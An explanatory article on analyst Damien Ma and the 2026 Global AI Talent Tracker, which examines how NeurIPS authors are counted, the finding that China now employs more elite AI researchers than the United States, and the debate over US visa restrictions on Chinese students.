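# Damien Ma on US–China AI competition and China's AI ecosystem

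## Who Damien Ma is and how the AI researcher counts are made

Damien Ma is an analyst of China's economy, politics and technology. Since December 2025 he has directed Carnegie China, the East Asian research centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. His main contribution to the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) is the 2026 edition of the Global AI Talent Tracker, written with Binyi Yang, which counts the authors at a leading AI conference by where they took their first degrees and where they work now. Ma and Yang found that more of these researchers now work in China than in the United States, and Ma has used the result to press for easier entry to the United States for Chinese graduate students. MacroPolo, a think tank that Ma founded and led at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, published the two earlier editions, but other people were their main authors.

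### From political risk to AI

Ma worked on Chinese political economy before he turned to AI. *Damien Ma*, a CV on Bold.pro, lists him at the US-China Business Council from 2006, where he helped produce its magazine, and from 2008 at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, where he helped build a China practice. According to ChinaFile's *Damien Ma*, he specialised in the intersection of Chinese policy and markets, especially energy and commodities, industrial policy, trade with the United States, and social and internet policy. His clients included institutional investors and the US government.

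His 2013 book with William Adams, *In Line Behind a Billion People*, is about China's shortages of things such as affordable housing, clean air and good schooling. According to the publisher's blurb on ChinaFile, China would have the world's largest economy within a decade, but this was the least important thing to know about the country because growth would constrain China more than empower it. Ma later edited volumes on the economics of air pollution in China and on what he calls China's economic arrival.

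He moved in 2013 to the Paulson Institute, which Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury secretary, had founded two years earlier to work on US–China relations. Ma led MacroPolo there from 2017 to 2025, according to *Damien Ma*, a profile by Gavekal, a research firm that lists him as a senior adviser. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment hired him the same year. In its announcement, *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025), Ma called the phrase "rise of China" anachronistic because, in his view, China has already arrived.

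Ma's background as a commodities analyst shows in his AI work. An energy analyst wants to know how much of a resource a country has, where it comes from and whether the supply will last, and Ma asks much the same about researchers. He measures an input to AI and does not forecast what AI systems will be able to do, or when either country will reach some level of capability. The format also owes something to MacroPolo, which the Paulson Institute (2020) described as preferring databases and interactive graphics to long research papers. A claim about where ten thousand people work is easier to check than a claim about which country is winning, but it leaves more about the competition unresolved.

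### Why count people

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Ma and Binyi Yang, 2026) divides the AI industry into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Ma and Yang take this scheme from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and observe that the United States and China hold different advantages across the layers. They find the competition most visible in models. Every few months an American lab releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at that moment, and a Chinese lab soon follows with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They argue that models are among the most complex technologies in recent memory and that elite researchers are the people who advance them. They count researchers because they see the contest over models as "essentially a proxy competition for talent".

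A practical consideration comes on top of this: people are countable. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) had already described talent as one of the most clearly quantifiable inputs to AI. An earlier MacroPolo analysis, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), gave the reason, which is that leading AI research was relatively open. Scientists put their names and employers on papers, and anyone can read the papers. (It follows that a researcher whose employer forbids publication drops out of the count.)

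The argument also depends on there being few such people. If any competent engineer could do the work, it would hardly matter where a few thousand conference authors lived. Ma spoke on this subject in October 2026 to the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR), a US non-profit. The summary of the talk in NCUSCR's *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) describes the pool of top talent as limited and its role in building the technology as crucial.

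The weakest part of the argument is its use of the number of elite researchers as a "proxy". Frontier models need such researchers, but the country with more of them will not necessarily build better models, because it could have too few chips for them to work with. Ma and Yang's own five layers allow for that possibility. The safest reading of their argument is that a head count measures one thing a country needs to compete on models, and that outsiders can measure it well.

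### How the tracker works

The procedure has four steps: choose the papers, sample their authors, code each author's career, and compute.

The papers are those accepted in a given year by NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. It is one of the most selective conferences in AI, and its reviewers accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, so MacroPolo treated the authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. In what follows, "elite AI researcher" means only someone who has had a paper accepted at NeurIPS. The papers cover making models more capable, running them with less computation, and adapting and compressing them. Ma and Yang say they kept to a single conference because it makes the editions comparable, identifies the people most likely to advance the technology, and extends a series that they describe as the only continuous one on elite AI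 talent over the last six years.

For the first edition, MacroPolo followed 675 researchers picked at random from the authors at NeurIPS 2019, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The second edition also used a random sample. The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang covered 10,280 of them (40%), according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

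With a random sample of 675, a share near one half has a margin of error of almost four percentage points either way. With 10,280, the margin would be under one point. But the larger group is not a random sample in the same sense. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to handle submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang traced the authors for whom they had a full history, from first degree to current employer. AI coding tools helped to process the records, and people checked the results. If authors in one country fill in their profiles more completely than authors in another, a bigger sample will not remove the skew.

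Coding an author means recording the country of their undergraduate degree, the country of their graduate study and their present employer. The undergraduate degree stands in for origin, so a "Chinese-origin" researcher in these studies is someone with an undergraduate degree from China, regardless of citizenship.

Two scientists whom Ma discusses in a November 2026 *Washington Post* article illustrate the rule. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises the article in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong, and now holds posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. Under the tracker's rules, Kaiming He counts as a Chinese-origin researcher who works in the United States. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but took a first degree at Princeton, so Li counts as American in origin.

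The country of a researcher's employer can be ambiguous too. Kaiming He did his work on deep residual learning, a technique that now underlies almost every generative AI model, in Beijing for Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company. The first edition, MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), handled such cases differently from chart to chart. Its breakdown of researchers at US institutions went by where the institution was headquartered, while its chart of where Chinese-origin researchers had ended up went by where they physically were. It also included current graduate students, so a second-year Stanford doctoral student from Nanjing appeared among the researchers in the United States.

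From the coded records the authors compute a handful of measures:

- A country's share by origin is the percentage of the sample with an undergraduate degree from that country, and its share by workplace is the percentage who work there now.
- A flow is the number of researchers who moved along a given path, for example from a first degree in China to a job in the United States. Ma and Yang also set opposite flows against each other, as a ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to US-origin researchers in China.
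- The retention rate is the share of researchers with an undergraduate degree from a country who now work in that country.
- The net gain or loss is the number of researchers who work in a country minus the number who took their undergraduate degree there.

In 2025, about 13% of the 10,280 researchers, or some 1,340 people, had taken a first degree in the United States, and 34%, or about 3,500, worked there. The US net gain is the difference between these two groups, which is a little over 2,150 using the rounded figures and 2,145 using the unrounded numbers behind Ma and Yang's report. The US retention rate is 89%, so roughly 1,190 of the 1,340 stayed, and the other 2,300 or so researchers in the country took their first degrees abroad.

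Net gains are head counts within a sample, so they grow with the sample size. Shares and retention rates can be compared across editions, but a net gain of 2,145 from a sample of ten thousand people cannot be compared directly with one from a study of 675. A country can also have high retention but a low net gain if it keeps most of its own graduates and attracts few people from elsewhere.

### The editions and who wrote them

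Before building the tracker, MacroPolo published *The Talent*, an early page on China's AI industry. *The Talent* criticized most maps of AI talent for showing a single moment and ignoring differences in quality. Both criticisms shaped the tracker, which follows researchers' career paths and draws on a selective conference.

*Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts*, published in May 2019, was a small pilot study of NeurIPS 2018. For the top of the field, it used an analysis by Joy Dantong Ma, a MacroPolo researcher (not Damien Ma), that covered all 113 people whose papers were chosen for oral presentation. For the tier below, MacroPolo randomly selected 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and looked each person up. The margin of error was 7.8 points. The estimate of how many Chinese researchers stay in the United States after graduate school was based on 14 people from the sample, 11 of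 whom had stayed, and had a margin of error of 22 points.

It also assigned origin a little differently, using an author's high school where the researchers could find it and the undergraduate degree otherwise. Someone who left China after high school for a first degree in the United States therefore counted as Chinese only if the researchers found the high school, and otherwise as American. MacroPolo acknowledged the limits of the exercise and wanted to add citation counts, other conferences and machine-learning contests as further measures. The tracker's later editions kept to the one conference.

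A second analysis, MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (July 2019), covered ten years of NeurIPS and 15,616 authors with accepted papers. It estimated from a sample how many had studied in China and where they had gone. It defined origin by undergraduate degree alone, as the tracker has done since.

| Edition | Conference | Accepted papers | Researchers covered | Main authors |
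|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (June 2020) | NeurIPS 2019 | 1,428 | 675, at random | Matt Sheehan, Ishan Banerjee |
| 2.0 (2023) | NeurIPS 2022 | 2,671 | A random sample, much smaller than in 3.0 | Ruihan Huang, AJ Cortese |
| 3.0 (23 September 2026) | NeurIPS 2025 | 5,823 | 10,280 of 25,677 authors, coded with AI tools | Damien Ma, Binyi Yang |

Ma's role changed over time. He ran the institution behind the first edition, but the Paulson Institute credits the study to Sheehan, a fellow at MacroPolo, and to Banerjee. In the launch statement, Sheehan concluded that America's advantage would disappear if it closed its doors to foreign researchers. Ma made the more general point at the time that policy needs sound data. For version 2.0, MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) identifies Huang and Cortese, both senior research associates at MacroPolo,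 as main authors. Version 3.0 carries Ma's byline, and its interpretations are his and Yang's.

NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the group these studies count as elite is much larger than it was. Ma and Yang acknowledge the growth but maintain that NeurIPS authors are still the "Navy Seals" of the field.

The figures for 2022 have also shifted a little. Version 2.0 put the Chinese-origin share for that year at 47%, while Ma and Yang report an 11-point rise to 57%, which implies 46%. The discrepancy is larger for where researchers work. MIT Technology Review, citing version 2.0, reported that about two-fifths of top researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28% in China, whereas Ma and Yang give 46% and 27%. The American share in 2025 is 34%, a drop of 12 points from Ma and Yang's 2022 figure but only about 6 to 8 from the older one.

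## China now employs more elite AI researchers than the United States

In 2025, 41% of the elite AI researchers whom Ma and Yang traced worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, by their figures, the United States led 46% to 27%. In MacroPolo's first count, of authors at NeurIPS 2019, American institutions employed nearly 60% of those researchers, about six times as many as Chinese institutions.

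| | 2019 | 2022, as first published | 2022, as given in 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | about 18% | 20% | 13% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 34% | not given | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States | 56% | not given | 32% | 21% |

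China was already the largest source of elite researchers in 2019, but most of them left. Since then, its share of elite researchers by origin and its retention rate have both doubled. China needed both changes to pass the United States. Chinese universities trained 57% of elite researchers in 2025, but if their graduates had chosen between countries as they did in 2022, about 34% of elite researchers would work in China and 40% in the United States. If retention had risen but the mix of origins had stayed the same as in 2022, the United States would still have led, by roughly 38% to 33%.

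The number of elite AI researchers in the United States may have grown even as the American share fell. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the elite workforce in the United States grew by around 60% over those three years, while China's more than tripled.

The rest of the world has shared little in this growth. China and the United States together employ three quarters of the researchers in the 2025 group. 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, puts Europe's share at 6.9%, South Korea's at 4.7%, Britain's at 3.0% and Singapore's at 2.6%. South Korea keeps 77% of the researchers it trains, compared with 69% for China, 89% for the United States and 60% for Europe. India's share of researchers by country of origin fell from 6.2% to 4%.

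The ranking of employers also changed. In 2022 Google ranked first, and eight of the top ten institutions were American. In 2025 Peking University ranked first and Tsinghua second, followed by KAIST, a South Korean science university that had been fifteenth. Five of the top ten were Chinese universities, and Google had dropped to seventh.

The exact ranking of institutions is less certain than the general shift. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, examined the affiliations on every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua ranked first in their data, Google second and Peking University third. Google's drop to seventh in Ma and Yang's ranking may therefore partly reflect which authors they could trace.

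### Two sets of figures for 2022

The size of the reversal depends on which 2022 figures are used, because Ma and Yang's differ from those in version 2.0. The US share of the workforce differs most. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) quotes it as 42%, while the 2026 edition puts it at 46.4%. The US share by origin was about 18% in version 2.0, according to OODA Loop, and is now 19.8%. These revisions, and smaller ones to China's shares, make the United States look stronger in 2022 and its later decline look steeper.

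The largest of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. 헤럴드경제 reports 1,460 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2022 group, which implies a total of about 3,150. In a random sample of that size, a share near one half has a margin of error of less than two percentage points.

One guess is that the gap comes from a switch from counting researchers by where they worked to counting them by where their employer was headquartered. The first edition mixed these two rules. The switch would not change where anyone earned their undergraduate degree, so the revised origin figures need another cause, and a guess there is that authors with incomplete career histories were removed.

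China overtook the United States whichever 2022 figures are used. The United States led by 14 points that year on the older figures and by 19 on the newer ones, but trailed by 6 in 2025.

### A net loss for the largest employer

China employs the most elite AI researchers, yet Ma and Yang report a net loss of 1,729 for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. Both results can be true because the net figures compare the number of researchers each country trained with the number who work there.

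About 57.4% of the 10,280 researchers (5,903) took their first degree in China. China retained 68.7% of this group (4,056), and 1,847 left. Only 118 people with first degrees from elsewhere came to work in China. Just 13.3% of the researchers took their first degree in the United States, but about twenty times as many people came to work there from elsewhere as came to China.

| | China | United States |
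|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree in the country | 5,903 | 1,369 |
| Of these, work there now | 4,056 | 1,214 |
| Of these, work elsewhere | 1,847 | 155 |
| Came with a first degree from another country | 118 | 2,300 |
| Total who work in the country | 4,174 | 3,514 |
| Net gain or loss | −1,729 | +2,145 |

Many of the elite researchers China trains leave, but it still employs more than the United States because it trains more than four times as many. Of the elite researchers working in China, 97% earned their first degree there. In the United States, 65% earned theirs abroad, little changed from about two thirds in 2019.

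Chinese-origin researchers are the largest group in the elite AI workforce in the United States. In 2025 they numbered about 1,250, slightly more than the 1,214 people with American first degrees. In 2019 they made up 27% of that workforce, while people with American first degrees made up 31%.

A net loss in this sense is also compatible with rapid growth, because it compares two groups of people at one moment, and many of the 1,847 left China years ago. A country can have such a loss only if it has trained people.

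### Thirty to one

The exchange of researchers between the two countries is even more lopsided. Ma and Yang found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China in 2025, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports this result alongside China's recent efforts to attract foreign scientists, which include a new visa and generous research grants.

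The ratio reflects where researchers were in 2025, regardless of when they moved there. Someone who left Nanjing for Stanford in 2005 counts as much as someone who left last year, so a policy China introduced two years ago could hardly have changed the ratio much yet.

About 21% of Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States and about 3% of US-origin researchers work in China, so the move to America is about seven times as common. The remaining factor of four in the imbalance comes from the larger number of Chinese graduates.

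The fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 has received more attention than it deserves. If 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 means that only about 42 US-origin researchers work in China. In 2022, the numbers were about 464 and 10, and two more US-origin researchers in China would have lowered the ratio to 39 to 1. The exchange is very one-sided in both years, but ten people are too few to measure how fast it is changing.

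Among elite researchers who work in the United States, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Yang also take this as a sign that the United States still attracts Chinese researchers. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the increase as unexpected, given the political tension and tighter immigration rules.

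The rise in the Chinese-origin share of elite AI researchers in the United States is real, but it is weak evidence that the country has become more attractive to them. China's graduates still go there in large numbers, but over the same period the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States fell from 32% to 21%. Those working in the United States also fell as a share of all elite researchers, from about 15% to 12%. They became a larger part of the American workforce because the share of the field held by other researchers in the United States fell proportionally more.

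### How far to trust the count

The 15,397 authors whom Ma and Yang did not trace may differ from those they did. China leads by 660 people in the traced group. If the United States led by 660 among the untraced authors, a margin of a little over four percentage points, the two countries would be level. Ma and Yang kept the method of earlier editions and had people check the AI-coded records, which guards against coding errors but not against differences between traced and untraced authors.

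The Economist did its own count, applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 51% of the authors had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, 凤凰网 reports. Nine of the ten universities that had trained the most authors as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of the authors, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American university on the list, for 1%.

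The Economist's 51% is six points below Ma and Yang's 57%. Sampling error could explain some of the gap, particularly since co-authors often come from the same country, so a sample of papers carries less information than a sample of unrelated people. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the 2026 tracker may somewhat overstate China's share. The two studies do agree about where researchers work. The Economist found that, for the first time, more papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* forecasts that this lead will grow.

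A harder problem is that some of the most important AI researchers publish little or nothing. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the models of OpenAI and Anthropic as closed and proprietary, and an engineer whose best work stays inside such a company may never appear at NeurIPS. Since the leading closed labs are mostly American, the omission probably makes the American share too low. China's lead, scaled up to all 25,677 authors, is about 1,650 people, and a few large labs could conceivably employ enough unpublished researchers of the same calibre to close it. Ma and Yang's reasons for keeping to one conference do not address people who do not publish. Even the comparison over time would be distorted if American labs published a smaller part of their work in 2025 than in 2022.

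Staff lists from particular labs offer a partial check on the tracker's figures for researchers' origins. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. The tracker's figure for elite researchers in the United States is 36%, even though it counts only first degrees. According to a leaked list, half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. NeurIPS authors are evidently a poor guide to the make-up of any one American lab.

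For China, the evidence from inside a lab fits the tracker better. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study of researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The study found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad, and also draws back people who spent years at American institutions.

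The count gives every author equal weight, whether they had the central idea of a famous paper or were the eighth name on a minor one. It also defines the elite broadly, since NeurIPS accepted roughly a quarter of more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. In version 2.0, MacroPolo looked separately at roughly the top 2% of researchers and found that far more of them worked in the United States than in China in 2022. The research data company Digital Science uses a looser definition of a researcher and counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. China's advantage seems to shrink as the standard rises. Whether the United States has kept its lead in the top 2% since 2022 matters more for the contest over frontier models than which country employs more NeurIPS authors overall.

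Using undergraduate degrees to assign origin is a smaller problem. It affects retention, the net figures and above all the 30-to-1 ratio, but not the 41% and 34%, which depend only on where people work. A student from Shanghai who earns a first degree in California and then goes home counts as an American who moved to China. Only about 42 people are in that category, so a few such cases would mean that the true flow of Americans is even smaller. Sheehan and Zhuang call the degree a "rough proxy" for country of origin, but MacroPolo and Carnegie China have applied the same rule in every edition of the tracker.

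### Those who stayed and those who never came

Chinese retention rose from 34% to 69% in six years, which might suggest that Chinese researchers are leaving the United States in large numbers. To test this, Sheehan and Zhuang returned to the first edition's sample, which included exactly 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, and looked up where each of them worked in late 2025.

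Of the 100 people, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had gone to other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, which is small enough to rule out an exodus from this group.

The ten who went to China were an accomplished set. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Yang Zhilin, one of the founders, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023, which makes the Kimi series of open-weight models. (Ten departures can matter a good deal if one of them is Yang.)

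Both findings can be true because they concern different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who had settled in the United States by 2019. The tracker uses a new group of authors each time, and most of the Chinese-origin authors in the 2025 group were not in earlier ones.

By a rough estimate, researchers from the 2019 group who returned to China would have raised its retention rate only from 34% to about 40%. Of every 100 Chinese-origin authors in that group, 56 were in the United States and 34 in China. At the rates Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 49 of the 56 would still be in the United States, and five or six would have moved to China.

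NeurIPS now accepts four times as many papers, and the Chinese-origin share of authors has doubled. If the number of authors grew in line with papers, the original 100 would now be among about 800. Around 73% of the 700 newcomers would have to work in China and 17% in the United States for the whole group to be 69% in China and 21% in the United States. The United States can therefore keep nearly everyone it had and still have a much smaller share.

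Sheehan and Zhuang reach a similar conclusion from the earlier editions, though they stress that the data are limited. They think more of China's best researchers choose not to come to America in the first place.

Where Chinese researchers go to graduate school seems to influence where they later work. In 2019, MacroPolo found that 88% of Chinese-origin researchers who attended graduate school in the United States stayed there to work. *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a data site by Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective that also draws on OpenReview profiles, finds that 79% of researchers with a doctorate from China now work in China. Researchers tend to stay where they earned their doctorate, and a growing number of Chinese graduates earn theirs in China.

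The 87% may not be final. The same site estimates that researchers who return to China typically do so seven to ten years after their doctorate. Some of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 were still students in 2019, and six were still doing doctoral or postdoctoral work in 2025. If the estimate is right, many of the younger researchers in the group have not yet reached the point at which those who return usually do so.

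## Why more Chinese researchers stay in China, and what Ma would change in US policy

Ma and Yang give two likely reasons why more Chinese-origin researchers now stay in China. China's booming AI industry makes it easier for graduates to find work there, which Ma calls a pull. Tighter US visa rules, which he calls a push, make it harder for them to come to the United States, especially for graduate study in science and engineering. Of the two, the US government directly controls only the visa rules.

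### Jobs at home

When the study came out, Ma described China's AI industry as "formidable" and named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as examples. According to The News International, he said pay at such firms was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. The tracker does not record salaries, so Ma based the comparison on his knowledge of the industry.

Sheehan and Zhuang also observe that five or ten years ago, China had few places to work at the forefront of AI. Chinese researchers can now do that work without moving across the world or working in a second language. Moonshot alone has raised more than a billion dollars. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary by a Financial Times writer, finds that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley.

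### The 2020 proclamation

On visa rules, Ma and Yang point to a proclamation that President Trump signed in May 2020, effective that June. It suspends the entry of Chinese nationals who want to study or do research in the United States on a student or exchange visa, if they have ties to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". The proclamation means by this Beijing's efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. Ties include funding from such an organisation and present or past study, employment or research there. A degree from a university that supports the strategy can therefore bar someone who has never done military work.

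The proclamation exempts undergraduates, US permanent residents, spouses of Americans, and people whose field would not help the strategy. An AI researcher would have trouble claiming that last exemption. The proclamation does not name any universities, so applicants cannot look up whether theirs is covered.

This is much less than a ban on Chinese students, but refusing someone a visa for graduate school may determine where they spend their whole career. Ma said in Odd Lots' *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, a podcast interview from April 2024, that where people go to graduate school is a key indicator of where they end up working. MacroPolo's 2019 data on Chinese-origin researchers support this.

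The proclamation is only one of the things pushing Chinese researchers away from the US. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in visa renewals from 2018, talk of banning Chinese students altogether, and customs officials who searched researchers' devices. Prosecutors brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

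### Telling push from pull

The tracker records where people went but not their reasons, which is presumably why Ma and Yang write "likely". There is some evidence about those reasons, but it is inconclusive.

The timing helps only a little in judging whether the proclamation raised retention. Chinese retention rose fastest between 2019 and 2022, and the proclamation took effect midway through that period. But a student it kept out in the autumn of 2020 would have been less than two years into a doctorate when researchers submitted papers to NeurIPS 2022, so its direct effect on that year's authors was probably modest. The pandemic also closed borders in the same months. By 2025 many more of the affected students would have been publishing, and retention had risen again, but China also had more good jobs by then.

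India offers a rough comparison. The proclamation does not apply to Indians, yet Ma and Yang found that the share of Indian researchers who work in the United States also fell between 2022 and 2025. Something else must have caused that decline, though it could still be something that pushes researchers away from the United States, since Indians face their own difficulties with US immigration.

Sheehan and Zhuang traced researchers who had already settled in America and found that most stayed even as Chinese companies caught up. Whatever changed therefore seems to affect mainly people who have not yet left China. Visa rules could have that effect, but so could a good job offer in Beijing to a new graduate with no house or family in California.

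A better test would compare graduates of Chinese universities that have defence ties with graduates of similar universities that do not. If the proclamation matters a lot, the first group's share in the United States should have fallen much further since 2020 than the second group's. Someone could run this test, because career histories like those the tracker uses include the university. For now, the evidence for the pull looks strong, and the push looks real, though its size is unknown.

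### What Ma said in 2024

Ma was more cautious on Odd Lots. He thought more Chinese researchers were staying home mainly because China had been building an AI industry and people go where the jobs are, an explanation he called "pretty simple". When the hosts pressed him on the wider decline in Asian researchers moving to America, he would not give a definitive cause. Countries might have become better at keeping people, the pandemic might have distorted the figures, or immigration might have become harder. He hoped the next edition would make the pattern clearer.

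Retention kept rising after travel resumed, so the pandemic can no longer be the main explanation. The new data do not show which of the other two explanations matters more, and Ma's greater emphasis on visas in 2026 rests more on judgement than on new measurement.

His picture of Chinese industry changed more. In 2024 he expected China to concentrate on industrial uses of AI, such as robotics, manufacturing and healthcare, and thought generative AI fit poorly with the country's system of government. Two years later, the two companies he cited as attracting researchers were known for generative AI. He had also warned of a glut of mid-level technicians. Ma told the New York Times, in a story carried by WRAL TechWire as *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, that China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, over 300 of them at its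 most elite universities. On the podcast he compared this to earlier Chinese bubbles, in which official enthusiasm draws in too many students and the market later corrects. Such a glut could coexist with strong demand for elite researchers.

### The case for repeal

NCUSCR organized Ma's October 2026 talk around what the United States can do to attract and keep top AI researchers. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of his *Washington Post* article, published the following month, Ma advises the United States to revoke the order from Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students, because rapid American progress at the AI frontier depends heavily on top talent from China.

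The United States depends on Chinese-origin researchers, who are the largest group in its elite AI workforce. Replacing them with Americans would take a long time. 凤凰网 reports that China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States.

Repealing the proclamation might not, by itself, restore even the 2022 share of Chinese-origin elite researchers who work in the United States. That share has fallen by a third since then, although the proclamation was already in force in 2022 and has not changed.

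It would also leave newer obstacles in place. Chen (2026) reports in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* that in July 2026 the United States limited student visas to four years. American doctorates usually take longer than that. The Straits Times adds that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. Experts cited by IANS caution that recent visa limits and research funding cuts may not show in the data yet, because many of the people counted chose America years ago.

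Sheehan and Zhuang want more than repeal: more investment in American high schools, research grants and predictable visas for foreign graduate students, and an environment where researchers from China and elsewhere want to stay.

### The security case

Supporters of the restrictions first point to espionage. A June 2025 presidential proclamation, quoted in the American magazine Reason (2025), cites a long-standing FBI warning that foreign adversaries use easy access to American universities to steal technical information and exploit expensive research. The proclamation accuses China of abusing student visas and of using visiting students to collect information at elite universities. A Fox News opinion article, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), calls for large, rapid cuts in the number of Chinese students on similar grounds. China's 2017 intelligence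 law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so Beijing could pressure even a student who did not arrive as a spy, years after a US consulate approved the visa.

A second worry is that doctoral students can legally acquire know-how in the United States and take it home. People learn much of the skill of building AI systems by working alongside experts. Li, a scholar at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, calls this know-how "the tacit layer" in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Yang Zhilin of Moonshot was the lead author of widely cited papers at Carnegie Mellon before returning to China, and many American start-ups now build on Chinese models such as Moonshot's. Sheehan and Zhuang themselves ask whether the United States is training people who will build its main rival's AI.

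Ma's own view that a small number of researchers matter a great deal strengthens this objection. If he is right, a handful of returnees can matter too, and a high average stay rate is only partly reassuring. If Chinese firms now offer comparable pay and frontier work, future students may also be more likely to go home than those who came ten years ago.

### How far the replies go

The main reply is that most of these students have stayed in the United States. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in US foreign policy, describes a "capture effect" in which American universities attract strong foreign students, keep many of them through their most productive years, and turn their work into American research and companies.

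Barring Chinese students from the US does not stop them from working in AI, either. Hsiao reports that the Hoover Institution and Stanford study of DeepSeek cites China's home-grown researchers as evidence that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap.

Suppose the United States admits 100 promising Chinese students and 88 stay, as in MacroPolo's 2019 data. China gets 12 researchers with American training. If the United States turns all 100 away and they pursue the same careers in China, China gets 100 with Chinese training. Turning them away weakens China only if each American-trained returnee is worth more than about eight researchers trained at home, and even then the United States loses the 88 who would have stayed. If only half of the students stayed, the threshold would fall to two. The case for openness therefore depends heavily on the stay rate, which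 better jobs in China could lower. This calculation also leaves out the damage one person could do by stealing the right files.

Others argue that the restrictions rest on an outdated view of who learns from whom. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* calls China a global leader in science and warns that blanket limits cut Americans off from its research. Joint US–Chinese papers have fallen by about 20% in recent years, mainly in sensitive engineering fields. Allen and Wong Leung (2025) also oppose the crackdown in *Trump's Crackdown on Chinese Students Ignores a Startling New Reality*. They work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, known for research critical of Beijing, so the restrictions' opponents include people who take the threat seriously.

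These replies are persuasive about Chinese students in general, but less so about the people the proclamation covers, who have ties to institutions that Washington links to the Chinese military. The stay rates do not separate that group from other Chinese researchers, and a graduate of a defence university may be a greater risk than the average applicant. *The Right Way to Bring Chinese STEM Talent Back to the U.S* (2021), a ChinaFile viewpoint article, accepted that some of Trump's measures answered legitimate concerns about illicit technology transfer, but found them often far broader than necessary and urged Biden to scrap much of the agenda. Ma's evidence supports narrowing the proclamation more clearly than it supports repealing it. A published list of institutions, or a review of what each applicant has worked on, would address much of the harm he describes while still screening for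 the riskiest cases.

### China's difficulty in recruiting foreigners

China, by contrast, keeps more of its own graduates but attracts few people from elsewhere, even though the government has made recruiting the world's best scientists a national priority and offers them a new visa and grants. Ma said on Odd Lots in 2024 that China relied mainly on its own people and imported little foreign talent.

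China has had individual successes. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists moves from the first half of 2026 in several fields, including one by a Nobel Prize winner. Not every move counts as foreign recruitment, because a scientist may be returning home.

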